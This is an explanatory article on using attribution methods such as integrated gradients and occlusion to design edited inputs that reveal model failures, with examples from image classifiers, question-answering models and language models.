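# Using Local Explanations to Find Nearby Inputs Where a Model Fails

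## Attributions, background features and counterfactual inputs

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave its output on one input. Researchers use such explanations to find errors that ordinary testing misses. If the explanation traces the output to a part of the input that should not matter, a tester can change that part, keep the rest and run the model again. If the model gets the edited copy wrong, the tester has found a failure close to an input that the model handled correctly. The simplest examples come from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories.

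Suppose a classifier that separates wolves from huskies correctly outputs "wolf" for a photograph of a wolf standing in snow. A map of the pixels that contributed most to this output is bright over the snow and dark over the animal. A tester cuts out the wolf, pastes it onto a lawn and runs the classifier again. The output is now "husky", which is wrong because the animal hasn't changed. Unless the pasting itself caused the switch, the first output depended on the snow.

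Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a classifier with this fault on purpose. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. When it labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, their explanation highlighted the snow. Their collection already held a husky in snow and a wolf without it, so they did not have to edit any pictures. Most testers lack such pictures, and photographs of two different animals differ in far more than the snow.

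### The basic terms

A local explanation covers one input, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives as a global example the artificial picture that maximises a model's score for some class. Neither kind can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that matters to the model overall may not matter near one input, and vice versa. An explanation of one wolf photograph is therefore a clue to the model's behaviour on that photograph and others close to it.

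An attribution is a local explanation made of scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for a model F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x). Each xᵢ may be a pixel, a patch or a word. Scores can be negative. For example, an absence of fatigue might count against a diagnosis of flu, while a headache might count for it.

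A background feature is a part or property of the input that should not affect the right answer to the question asked. In pictures, it is often the actual background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) represents this with a mask m that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The foreground x ⊙ m determines the label, while the remainder x ⊙ (1 − m) determines some other attribute, such as the habitat, that tends to accompany the label in the training data. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) sorted pictures by how much attribution fell outside the object and found that water and coasts scored highly for ships, and twigs and branches for birds.

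A background feature can also be something other than scenery, such as a dark strip at the edge of an image. *Seeing Why* (2026) describes a qubit-based image classifier whose attributions for leopards ran along the top edge of the picture. The leopard pictures in the data happened to have a dark top row. For the typical leopard, 89% of the net evidence lay in a border two pixels wide that covers 23% of the area. When the researchers blanked that border, accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, and accuracy over all classes fell from 62% to 47%. Blanking the border also removes some of the leopard itself, so a newly trained model provides useful further evidence. After the researchers trimmed the edges and trained the same design again, the border's share of the leopard evidence dropped to 17%.

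Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example that changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review should not change a program's rating of its sentiment. They stress that an analyst has to judge which features should matter for a particular use. Snow, for example, is a background feature when the task is to identify an animal, but it is central when the task is to identify the season.

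A counterfactual input is a copy of an input with one chosen factor changed. Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the input as it would have been if the irrelevant factor Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. A single pair with different outputs therefore shows that the model is not invariant, but finding a pair with equal outputs doesn't rule out differences on other pairs.

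Changing exactly one thing is harder than the definition suggests. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) moves a bird to another habitat by cutting it out along its outline and pasting it onto another photograph, after erasing the bird already there. In a related set of edits, the paper erases an object and keeps its surroundings to test whether a model still reports the object. Erased objects can leave a shadow, and a model may then respond to the shadow. Dropping the affected items lowered the measured influence of context, averaged over 30 models, from 0.274 to 0.228.

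Reliance is the dependence of a model's output on a feature when the rest of the input stays fixed. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure it as a difference between two runs. Let z_c(x) be the classifier's raw score for its chosen class c on picture x, and let x∖q be the same picture without the cue q. Then

Δ_q(x) = z_c(x) − z_c(x∖q),

and a positive value means that the cue supported the prediction. The label itself need not change. Suppose that "wolf" scores 6 and "husky" 2 on the snow picture, and that "wolf" drops to 3 on the lawn while "husky" stays put. The classifier relies on the snow and still gets the animal right.

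A failure is a wrong answer on an input whose right answer the tester knows. Reliance comes in degrees, while a failure either happens or does not, so a model can rely heavily on a background feature without failing on any copy the tester has tried. A failure on an edited copy is either oversensitivity, where the output changes but the right answer does not, as with the wolf on the lawn, or overstability, where the right answer changes but the output does not. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) found overstability in a model that answers questions about pictures. The model correctly output "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, but it also output "very" when asked how spherical they were.

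### Three ways to compute an attribution

The quickest method takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input, that is, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given picture I₀ a linear function approximates it:

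S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The brightness of each pixel on the map is the size of the corresponding entry of w. For colour pictures, it is the largest value over the colour channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. A small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot, which is close to what a tester wants to know, provided the planned change is also small.

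The gradient can mislead when the change to the input is large, as when swapping snow for grass. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would show x as irrelevant, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a classifier that is already certain of "wolf" because of the snow can have a gradient near zero for the snow pixels, even though replacing the snow would change its output.

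Occlusion avoids the difficulty by making a large change and observing the result. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether the model was identifying the object or using the surrounding context. With a picture of a Pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the model does locate objects. The drop shows that the model relied on the dog, but it may also have relied partly on the surroundings.

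Occlusion doesn't require access to the network's weights, but it does require rerunning the network for every position of the square. A picture with a grey square on it is also off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in training, so the score may drop for that reason alone. LIME, the explanation method of Ribeiro and colleagues, extends the idea by greying out many random sets of patches and rerunning the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as the patches' attribution scores.

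Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, keeps the gradient but collects it along a path. It needs a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information: typically a black image for pictures, or a string of zero vectors for text. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

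Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. Because of completeness, if the scores do not add up to the change in output, the sum needs more points.

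The baseline determines what the scores explain. Mudrakarta and colleagues used the original image with an empty question as their baseline, so their scores attributed the answer to the words alone. They had to exclude every case where the model gave the same answer to the empty question, because there was no change to attribute. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is zero for every black pixel, so a black border would score zero even if the model relied on it.

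These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Occlusion, which sets one variable to zero at a time, attributes 1 to each, because zeroing either one brings the output to zero. Which attribution is more useful depends on the edit the tester has in mind, since lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 leaves the output at 1, but removing x₂ reduces it to 0.

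All of this also applies to language models, with words or word fragments in place of pixels. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) lists integrated gradients as a widely used method for these models.

### Counterfactual explanations and activation readings

An attribution ranks the parts of an input without changing it. A counterfactual explanation reports a change to the input, ideally the smallest, that would have produced a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and was refused a loan. The bank's program would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. A decision can have several counterfactual explanations, since the program might also have approved the loan if the applicant had owed less.

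*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) contrasts the methods in causal terms. Counterfactual explanations address whether a feature was necessary for the output, while other methods mostly address whether it was sufficient.

A counterfactual explanation also differs from what a tester calls a counterfactual input. An algorithm that searches for the smallest change that flips "wolf" to "husky" may alter the ears, the snow or both, and it stops only when the output flips. If it alters the ears enough, the animal may really look like a husky, and the new output would not be a mistake. A tester decides in advance to change the snow, leaves the animal unchanged, and learns something whether or not the output flips.

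Researchers also study a network's activations, the numbers its units take on for a given input, to learn what the network represents. Zeiler and Fergus found a group of units in the fifth layer of their network that responded to grass in the background, across pictures with little else in common. This shows that the network detects grass, but not whether any animal's score depends on it. The feature that produces the strongest response can differ from the one that matters most to the classification. In one photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer response was to the lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel harmed the classification most.

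Some researchers change activations as well as reading them. Wang and Lu run a classifier on a picture with a cue and on a copy without it, then replace the activations at the cue's location in one run with those from the other. In early layers, this undoes the cue's effect on the prediction. Past a certain depth, it has little effect because the cue's influence no longer depends on that location. Editing the cue out of the picture avoids this problem because the cue then never reaches any layer.

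The word "attribution" is also used for scores that rank a model's internal components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the insides of language models use gradient times input, a one-step version of integrated gradients, under the name "attribution patching". Attributions over the input rank words or pixels, which a tester can edit without changing the model.

### Why test accuracy can hide reliance on the background

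Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, a random portion of the data held back from training. Suppose that 95% of the wolves in a collection stand in snow and 95% of the huskies do not. The rule "snow means wolf" then scores about 95% on any test set drawn from that collection, because snow predicts wolves there as well as it did in training. A model that recognises wolves but makes a few mistakes could get the same score, so developers can't tell the two apart by accuracy alone.

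Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing once they varied the positions. At least three rules fit the original data, based on shape, number of white pixels and position, and they could not have been distinguished by testing with the original arrangement.

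Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from message headers and is unrelated to religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. After the researchers removed many such features and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Delzer and Bender add that the data used to choose and tune models often contains the same false cue, so the selection process can favour models that rely on it.

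New test data can expose the problem. *SwordBench* (2026) uses CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs showing animals in their usual habitats and the same kinds of animal in unusual places, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models, which match pictures to written descriptions, do markedly worse on the unusual ones. These are separate photographs, so pose and lighting may differ along with habitat. Someone also had to suspect that habitat mattered before collecting them, just as someone had to think of position before moving the stars and moons. An attribution can point to a feature nobody had suspected, as it did with the dark row above the leopards.

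## Turning an attribution into a test

To find out whether a model would fail on a slightly different input, a tester has to use the attribution scores to predict how an edit would change the output, then make the edit and run the model again. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, trained a network to identify what type of answer a question needs, such as a date or a number. Integrated gradients showed that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. That score is suspicious but doesn't establish a failure. It suggests that replacing "Charles" with another name might change the network's output, even though the correct answer type would stay the same.

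### The procedure

The tester starts with an input that the model handles correctly and takes these steps:

1. Compute the attribution for the model's output.
2. Mark every part with a high score that should not matter, and every part with a low score that should.
3. Write down what each mark predicts about an edited copy.
4. Edit the marked part, leave the rest alone and work out the right answer for the edited copy.
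5. Make control edits, which are changes of similar size to parts that the attribution marks as unimportant.
6. Run the model on all the copies.
7. Compare the effect of the main edit with the effect of the control edits.

Step 2 requires knowledge of the task, because the scores show what influenced the model, not what should have. For question answering, this knowledge is common. Mudrakarta and colleagues point out that most people are good at answering questions, so they can pick out the important words even if they can't check a whole dataset.

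A high score on an irrelevant feature and a low score on a relevant one predict different failures. If the grass scores highly in a picture of a cow, the tester removes the grass and expects the output to change even though the right answer hasn't, which would be oversensitivity. If the cow itself has a low score, the tester removes the cow and expects the output to stay the same even though the right answer has changed, which would be overstability.

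Each test also needs its own comparison. If removing the grass changes the output, the tester also has to remove a low-scoring patch of sky of the same size, to check whether any edit that large would have done the same. If removing the cow leaves the output unchanged, editing a high-scoring part is a more useful comparison than removing the sky, because it shows whether the output can change at all.

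### A toy classifier

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cow. It uses three features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and adds them up into a logit, the raw score that it then converts into a probability:

logit = animal + 3 × grass + 0.1 × sky − 2.1,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

For a cow in a field under an open sky, all three features are 1. The logit is 2.0 and the probability is 0.88, so the classifier correctly outputs "cow".

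With a baseline where every feature is 0, the contributions to the logit are 1 for the animal, 3 for the grass and 0.1 for the sky. They sum to 4.1, the difference between the input's logit of 2.0 and the baseline's logit of −2.1, as completeness requires. Because this logit is a plain sum, integrated gradients and occlusion give the same three numbers.

Grass has the highest score but should not matter, so the tester predicts that removing it will make the classifier answer incorrectly. The animal is the only feature that should matter, but its score is a third of the grass's, so the tester predicts that the classifier will still answer "cow" after the cow is removed. Editing the sky is the control.

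| Copy | Logit | Probability of "cow" | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.88 | cow | cow |
| Grass removed | −1.0 | 0.27 | no cow | cow |
| Sky removed (control) | 1.9 | 0.87 | cow | cow |
| Animal removed | 1.0 | 0.73 | cow | no cow |

Both predictions hold. Removing the grass lowers the probability of "cow" by 0.61, while removing the sky lowers it by only 0.01, so the drop isn't just the effect of removing any feature. The classifier also predicts "cow" for an empty field.

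The scores alone don't show whether removing the grass will change the answer. If the constant in the formula were 0 instead of −2.1, the contributions would still be 1, 3 and 0.1, but removing the grass would lower the probability only from 0.98 to 0.75, and the output would still be "cow". An attribution helps a tester choose what to edit, but whether the edit changes the answer also depends on how far the model's original output is from the decision threshold.

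### What the control edits measure

The toy classifier barely responds to the control edit, but real models often change their answers after edits that should make no difference. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together, whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. The model's answer switched from "yes" to "no" when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left. Across five open models, 4–9% of such harmless edits changed the answer. Shifting the picture sideways by up to 16 pixels changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. A tester who removes some grass and gets a new answer may therefore be seeing only this general instability.

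The control edit also needs as many attempts as the main edit, because each attempt is another chance to change the model's answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered copies of each picture. One of the models, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, gave a different answer on 7% of the copies, but 36% of the pictures had at least one such copy. If a tester tries 27 edits on the highlighted part and only one elsewhere, the highlighted part will look more important even if it isn't.

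*Shift-Reliance Alignment* includes the control in its definition of reliance:

reliance = P(wrong answer after a misleading edit) − P(wrong answer after a matched control edit).

For the toy classifier's reliance on grass, this difference is 0.73 − 0.13 = 0.60. The paper matches its controls closely. When it tests whether a model still reports an erased object, the control uses the same edited picture but asks about an unrelated object that is also absent, so any damage from the erasing affects both. When it tests the effect of written text, the misleading edit adds a sentence that denies the object is there, and the control adds one that agrees it is. Placebo edits, which should have no effect, moved the answers of two models by about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. The paper doesn't use attributions, but its controls would work equally well in a test that does.

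A control edit can't show whether the main edit has changed the right answer. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, deleted the highest-scoring word from film reviews and checked whether a small classifier changed its verdict. The verdict changed for 17.57% of the reviews, but only 1.71% remained after an automatic filter removed the copies that no longer meant the same or no longer read naturally. The highest-scoring word is often the one that carries the opinion, such as "superb", so a classifier that changes its verdict when that word is deleted may be working properly. Most of these apparent failures come from skipping step 2, where the tester asks whether the high-scoring part should matter.

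### The 2018 experiments on question answering

In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues applied the whole procedure to three question-answering models, one for pictures, one for tables and one for passages of text. All three models are weak by present standards.

The picture model chose its answers from the 3,000 most frequent in its training data and got 61.1% of the validation questions right. The researchers computed integrated gradients for the words of each question. High scores mostly went to words such as "there", "what", "how" and "doing", while nouns often scored close to zero.

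The nouns' low scores predicted overstability. In the question about the symmetrical bricks, only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and also asked how soon the bricks were fading and how fast the bricks were speaking. The model still answered "very" each time.

They then ran a larger version of this test. In each question that the model had answered correctly, they replaced the subject with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". On average across ten such nouns, 75.6% of the answers stayed the same. The picture alone explains part of this, because the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question. The remaining words in the question, such as "how many", probably explain much of the rest. The test shows that the model made little use of the subject. It is weaker evidence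 that the model answers wrongly, since a question about the colour of a childhood has no right answer. The test also has no comparison figure for replacing high-scoring words.

The high-scoring generic words predicted oversensitivity. The researchers used these words to write short phrases that don't change a question's meaning, and put the phrases in front of every question. For comparison, they did the same with phrases made of low-scoring words.

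| Phrase placed before the question | Words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 6 | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | 4 | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | 5 | 31.7% |
| All three combined | – | 19% |
| Control: "tell me" | 2 | 51.3% |
| Control: "answer this" | 2 | 55.7% |
| Control: "answer this for me" | 4 | 49.8% |
| All three controls combined | – | 46.9% |

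In the combined figures, a question counts as correct only if the model answered it correctly with each of the three phrases. Accuracy fell by 42.1 points with the high-scoring phrases and by 14.2 points with the controls. About a third of the drop would therefore have occurred with any added phrase. Without the controls, the researchers would have attributed the whole drop to the high-scoring words.

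The control phrases are shorter on average, which could explain some of the remaining gap, but length can't explain all of it. "In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, yet accuracy was 17.3 points lower with "in not many words". The controls are therefore good evidence that the attribution picked out words with an unusually large effect on this model.

These results don't show that a tester needs attributions to find such phrases. The researchers wrote the phrases by hand, using the scores to choose words, and did not compare them with phrases written by people who hadn't seen the scores. An automated search would make that comparison easier.

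### Tables and passages

The table model, Neural Programmer, turns a question into a short program of operations, such as "first" (take the first row) or "max", and runs it on a table from Wikipedia. It answered 33.5% of the validation questions correctly. Mudrakarta and colleagues computed attributions for its choice of each operation and found that irrelevant words often triggered an operation. For example, "not" triggered "next", "last" and "min".

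They wrote four phrases using these triggers, including "if its all the same" and "one way or another", and attached them before or after the questions. Together the phrases cut accuracy to 3.3%, while two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", cut it to 27.1%. Two of the trigger phrases alone cut accuracy to 5.6%, so using four phrases rather than two explains little of the difference. Relative to the model's original accuracy, the gap between trigger and control phrases was larger than for the picture model, and the controls did less harm.

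The same scores led to two further tests. One removed the word "at" from "what ethnicity is at the top?", where it had triggered the operation "next", and the model then gave a wrong answer. The other deleted words of this kind from all the questions, which lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. This matters in practice because people often leave such words out when typing a search.

The other test concerned the order of the rows. For a question about which nation earned the most gold medals, the model selected the operation "first", with "gold" as a trigger. Its answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. On a version of the validation data with altered tables, accuracy fell to 23%. No word in the question stands for row order, so no score could directly show that the model relied on it. The researchers inferred this from the operation that "gold" had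 triggered.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to predict which edits to a passage of text would make a model answer incorrectly. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had earlier shown that reading-comprehension models often fail when someone adds a sentence that resembles an answer but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Mudrakarta and colleagues took 1,000 such additions to passages that the model had handled correctly, of which 508 had caused errors. They expected an addition to cause no error if it lacked a noun or adjective from the question that had a high attribution score. Of the additions that lacked such a word, 63% caused no error, compared with 40% of the others.

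In a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, "Australia" had a high score. Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not affect the answer, but changing the sentence to put Adelaide in Australia did. Examples like this support the prediction more directly than the percentages do. An added sentence that contains the high-scoring word probably also shares more words with the question overall, which alone could make it more distracting.

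### Follow-ups on question answering

*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) repeated the phrase test on models that answer questions about photographs taken by blind people. Halbe computed the attributions on a different model, trained on a larger dataset, and used the high-scoring words to test these models. The best of them, Pythia, answered 53% of the unedited questions correctly. A prefix combining "in not many words" with "what is the answer to" lowered its accuracy to 38.16%, close to the 35.43% it reached with no question.

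Halbe's test extends the 2018 result to new models but lacks its controls, because every phrase contains words he considered important. One of his attacks, "answer this for me", was a control phrase in 2018. It lowered accuracy to 46.27%, while "in not many words" lowered it to 42.29%. The gap between these two four-word phrases was 4 points, compared with 17 for the older model.

Halbe did not find the same overstability. When he changed a question's meaning by replacing low-scoring words, Pythia mostly output "unanswerable", and he concluded that it was robust in this respect. That may be too generous, because a model that outputs "unanswerable" for almost any odd wording would pass this test without using the changed word. Pythia already gave this output for 58% of the normal questions, and the strongest prefix raised the share to 97%.

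Essay-scoring models can have both faults at once. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) deleted the 40% of words with the lowest integrated-gradients scores and found that one model's marks changed by less than 1%. In an earlier study, deleting a similar number of words had lowered the same model's marks by 20%, so the attribution did identify words that had little effect on the mark. Yet adding three words to a 350-word essay could change the mark by 50%. The added words had high attribution scores, but the researchers computed those scores after finding the words, so this part of the study doesn't show that the scores predict the failures.

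Changing a part of the input that has a high score may not change the model's answer. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) describes a question that depended on whether two films were both documentaries. The model correctly answered "yes", and integrated gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary" in the passage. But when the researchers changed one or both of the words to "romance", the model still answered "yes" every time, so it was overstable on a part with a high score. Step 2 wouldn't mark either word as suspicious, because the high scores look like sound reasoning, so a tester who edited only the marked parts would have missed this failure.

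They repeated this for 50 questions and checked how well the scores predicted whether any of the edits would change the answer. The best methods that score single words, including integrated gradients, were right for 72% of the questions. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 52%. A method that scores pairs of words, such as a word in the question and one in the passage, was right for 84%. Scoring pairs may have worked better because answering a comparison question depends on relating words to each other. The methods' accuracies are all somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off for a "high" score that gave each method its best result on the same 50 questions.

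Ye and colleagues also found that changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the answer. As with the order of rows in a table, the attribution methods could not show this.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 phrase experiment, with both attribution-based phrases and matched controls, on a model from 2025 or 2026. Related experiments suggest that harmless-looking phrases now do much less damage. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that each of ten personas and polite openings moved accuracy by at most 1.2 points on 300 test items per dataset. Nobody had chosen these phrases for their attribution scores, so they resemble the 2018 controls more than the attacks, and even the weakest of those controls lowered the picture model's accuracy by 5.4 points.

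*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect of putting additions in front of logic problems that recent models had solved. Short neutral phrases sometimes changed individual answers, but their effect did not carry over reliably to other problems. Sequences of numbers, optimised to change answers and fed to the model in place of words, were far more effective. On Qwen3.6, they overturned 72–90% of the correct answers under new wordings and prompts. The test set was small, with six logical forms for each kind of judgment, but the result suggests that a model can resist ordinary phrases and still be very sensitive to optimised additions.

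Changes inside the question can still lower accuracy. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) added unnecessary details about colour, shape or position to 1,000 questions about pictures. They checked that the meaning hadn't changed by comparing people's answers to the old and new versions. On yes/no and number questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell in all but one of the comparisons, by up to 13%. There were no control edits of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the details and how much from the longer questions.

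Chen and Besenk come closest to a modern test of the attribution itself, though they tested small classifiers, not question answering. They had a language model delete or soften one word in each text, chosen either by its occlusion score or at random. After filtering, 4.63% of the edits guided by scores changed the output, compared with 3.91% of the random ones. The difference is reliable across their 12 combinations of model and dataset, but small. Having a language model make the edit, instead of just deleting the word, made a much bigger difference (4.27% of edits changed the output, against 1.48%).

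The gain may be small partly because they always edited the highest-scoring word, whether or not it should have mattered. Their clearest finds are words that a tester following step 2 would have marked. In one case, deleting "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European shares changed the topic the classifier assigned.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) illustrate the importance of that step in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, a study of Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-3 models. They removed each word of a prompt in turn and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's response. They then asked the same model whether the response depended on that word, which automates step 2 by using the model's judgment in place of the tester's. Finally, they suppressed one word by blanking the numbers the model had stored for it, and let the model answer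 again.

On a set of school maths problems, the smallest model got 72.3% right without suppression. Suppressing the highest-scoring word, relevant or not, reduced this to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number needed for the calculation. Suppressing the highest-scoring word that the model judged irrelevant raised accuracy to 81.2%. Suppressing a random word gave 73.5%, so the gain didn't come from suppression alone. Both the scores and the judgment of relevance were needed to find the words to suppress.

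This is good evidence that recent models rely on words that should not matter, although here the reliance mostly led to wrong answers, which the edit corrected. Some caution is needed because the suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations, and a negation can easily change the right answer. The gain was also much smaller for the largest model, which went from 91.6% to 93.4%.

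Overstability also persists. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the correct count, for example of an animal's legs. It reports that a small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the original pictures, and in 131 of those it gave the same number after the edit. Rewording the question barely helped, with 120 of 132 answers unchanged. The pairs came from an existing dataset rather than from attributions, so it is still unknown whether low attribution scores on the legs would have predicted these failures.

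## What makes a counterfactual input nearby

Every test so far compares a model's output on an input with its output on an edited copy. The comparison shows the effect of the edited part only if little else differs. An error on a photograph of a different wolf is weak evidence that the snow matters, because the pose and the light have changed as well.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) defines the neighbourhood of an input x as all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each paired with its correct answer. Here d is a distance measure and ε is a limit the tester chooses. Experts made small edits to test examples from ten language datasets, and most of the edits changed the correct answer. For example, a caption about two chow dogs became a caption about three. Models did worse on the edited examples, by up to 25% in some cases. The experts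 judged for themselves what counted as a small edit, without a formula for d.

A useful copy must differ only slightly from the original and look natural, and the tester must know how the change affects the right answer. These requirements can conflict. Covering the snow with a grey square doesn't change the wolf or the right answer, but it looks unnatural. An image-editing model can replace the snow with convincing grass, but it may also alter the wolf's fur.

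### Measuring distance

Wachter and colleagues search for the closest input that produces a chosen output. They solve

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's output on the copy and y′ is the target output. The squared term penalises missing the target, the distance term penalises moving far from x, and λ sets the balance between them. In practice, they minimise the sum for one value of λ, raise λ and repeat until the output is close enough to the target.

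The choice of distance function d determines which altered copy of the input counts as closest. Suppose a score equals 2a + b and has to rise by 5. Raising a by 2 and b by 1 gives the smallest sum of squared changes, which is 5, compared with 6.25 for raising a alone by 2.5. But raising a alone gives the smallest sum of absolute changes, which is 2.5, compared with 3 for raising both. Absolute distance concentrates a change in fewer features than squared distance does, so a tester who wants to know which feature mattered will usually prefer it.

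The units matter too. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their LSAT admission score and their race. They then searched for the closest inputs that would receive an average prediction. For one student with an above-average prediction, three distances gave these results:

| Distance | Grade average | LSAT score |
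|---|---|---|
| Original student | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared changes | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled | 3.7 | 32.4 |

Grade averages span a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so the unscaled distance treats a drop of five grade points as a modest change and produces an impossible student. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

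where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data.

For the Black students in their examples, the closest solution under this distance also changed the student's race to white, which shows that the network relied on race. Race stayed the same for the white students, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to those predictions, because the search reports only one of the changes that would produce the desired result. A tester who suspects a particular feature should edit that feature directly.

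In a linear model, the smallest edit that changes the output, measured by straight-line distance, changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues use this in *FIMAP* (2021) to turn a model's smallest output-changing edit into an attribution. On simple data with two features, its directions were nearly identical to LIME's for most points. Like a gradient map, this attribution is a better guide to small edits than to large ones.

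Many other distances are in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that the choice significantly affects results. The usual formulas also don't track human judgment well. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactual explanations. They compared the ratings with the number of changed features, the total size of the change, and the counterfactual's average distance from its five nearest training examples, a rough measure of naturalness. Across all the explanations, none of the three correlated with the overall rating at more than 0.1 in absolute value. The participants judged the quality of explanations, not the similarity of inputs, so this is only indirect evidence about nearness.

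Language models also can't reliably identify the smallest change to an input that would alter their own answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that the changes models proposed usually altered their answers but were far larger than necessary. When the models were asked for minimal changes, there was a trade-off between keeping a change small and altering the answer.

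### Pixels, negations and backgrounds

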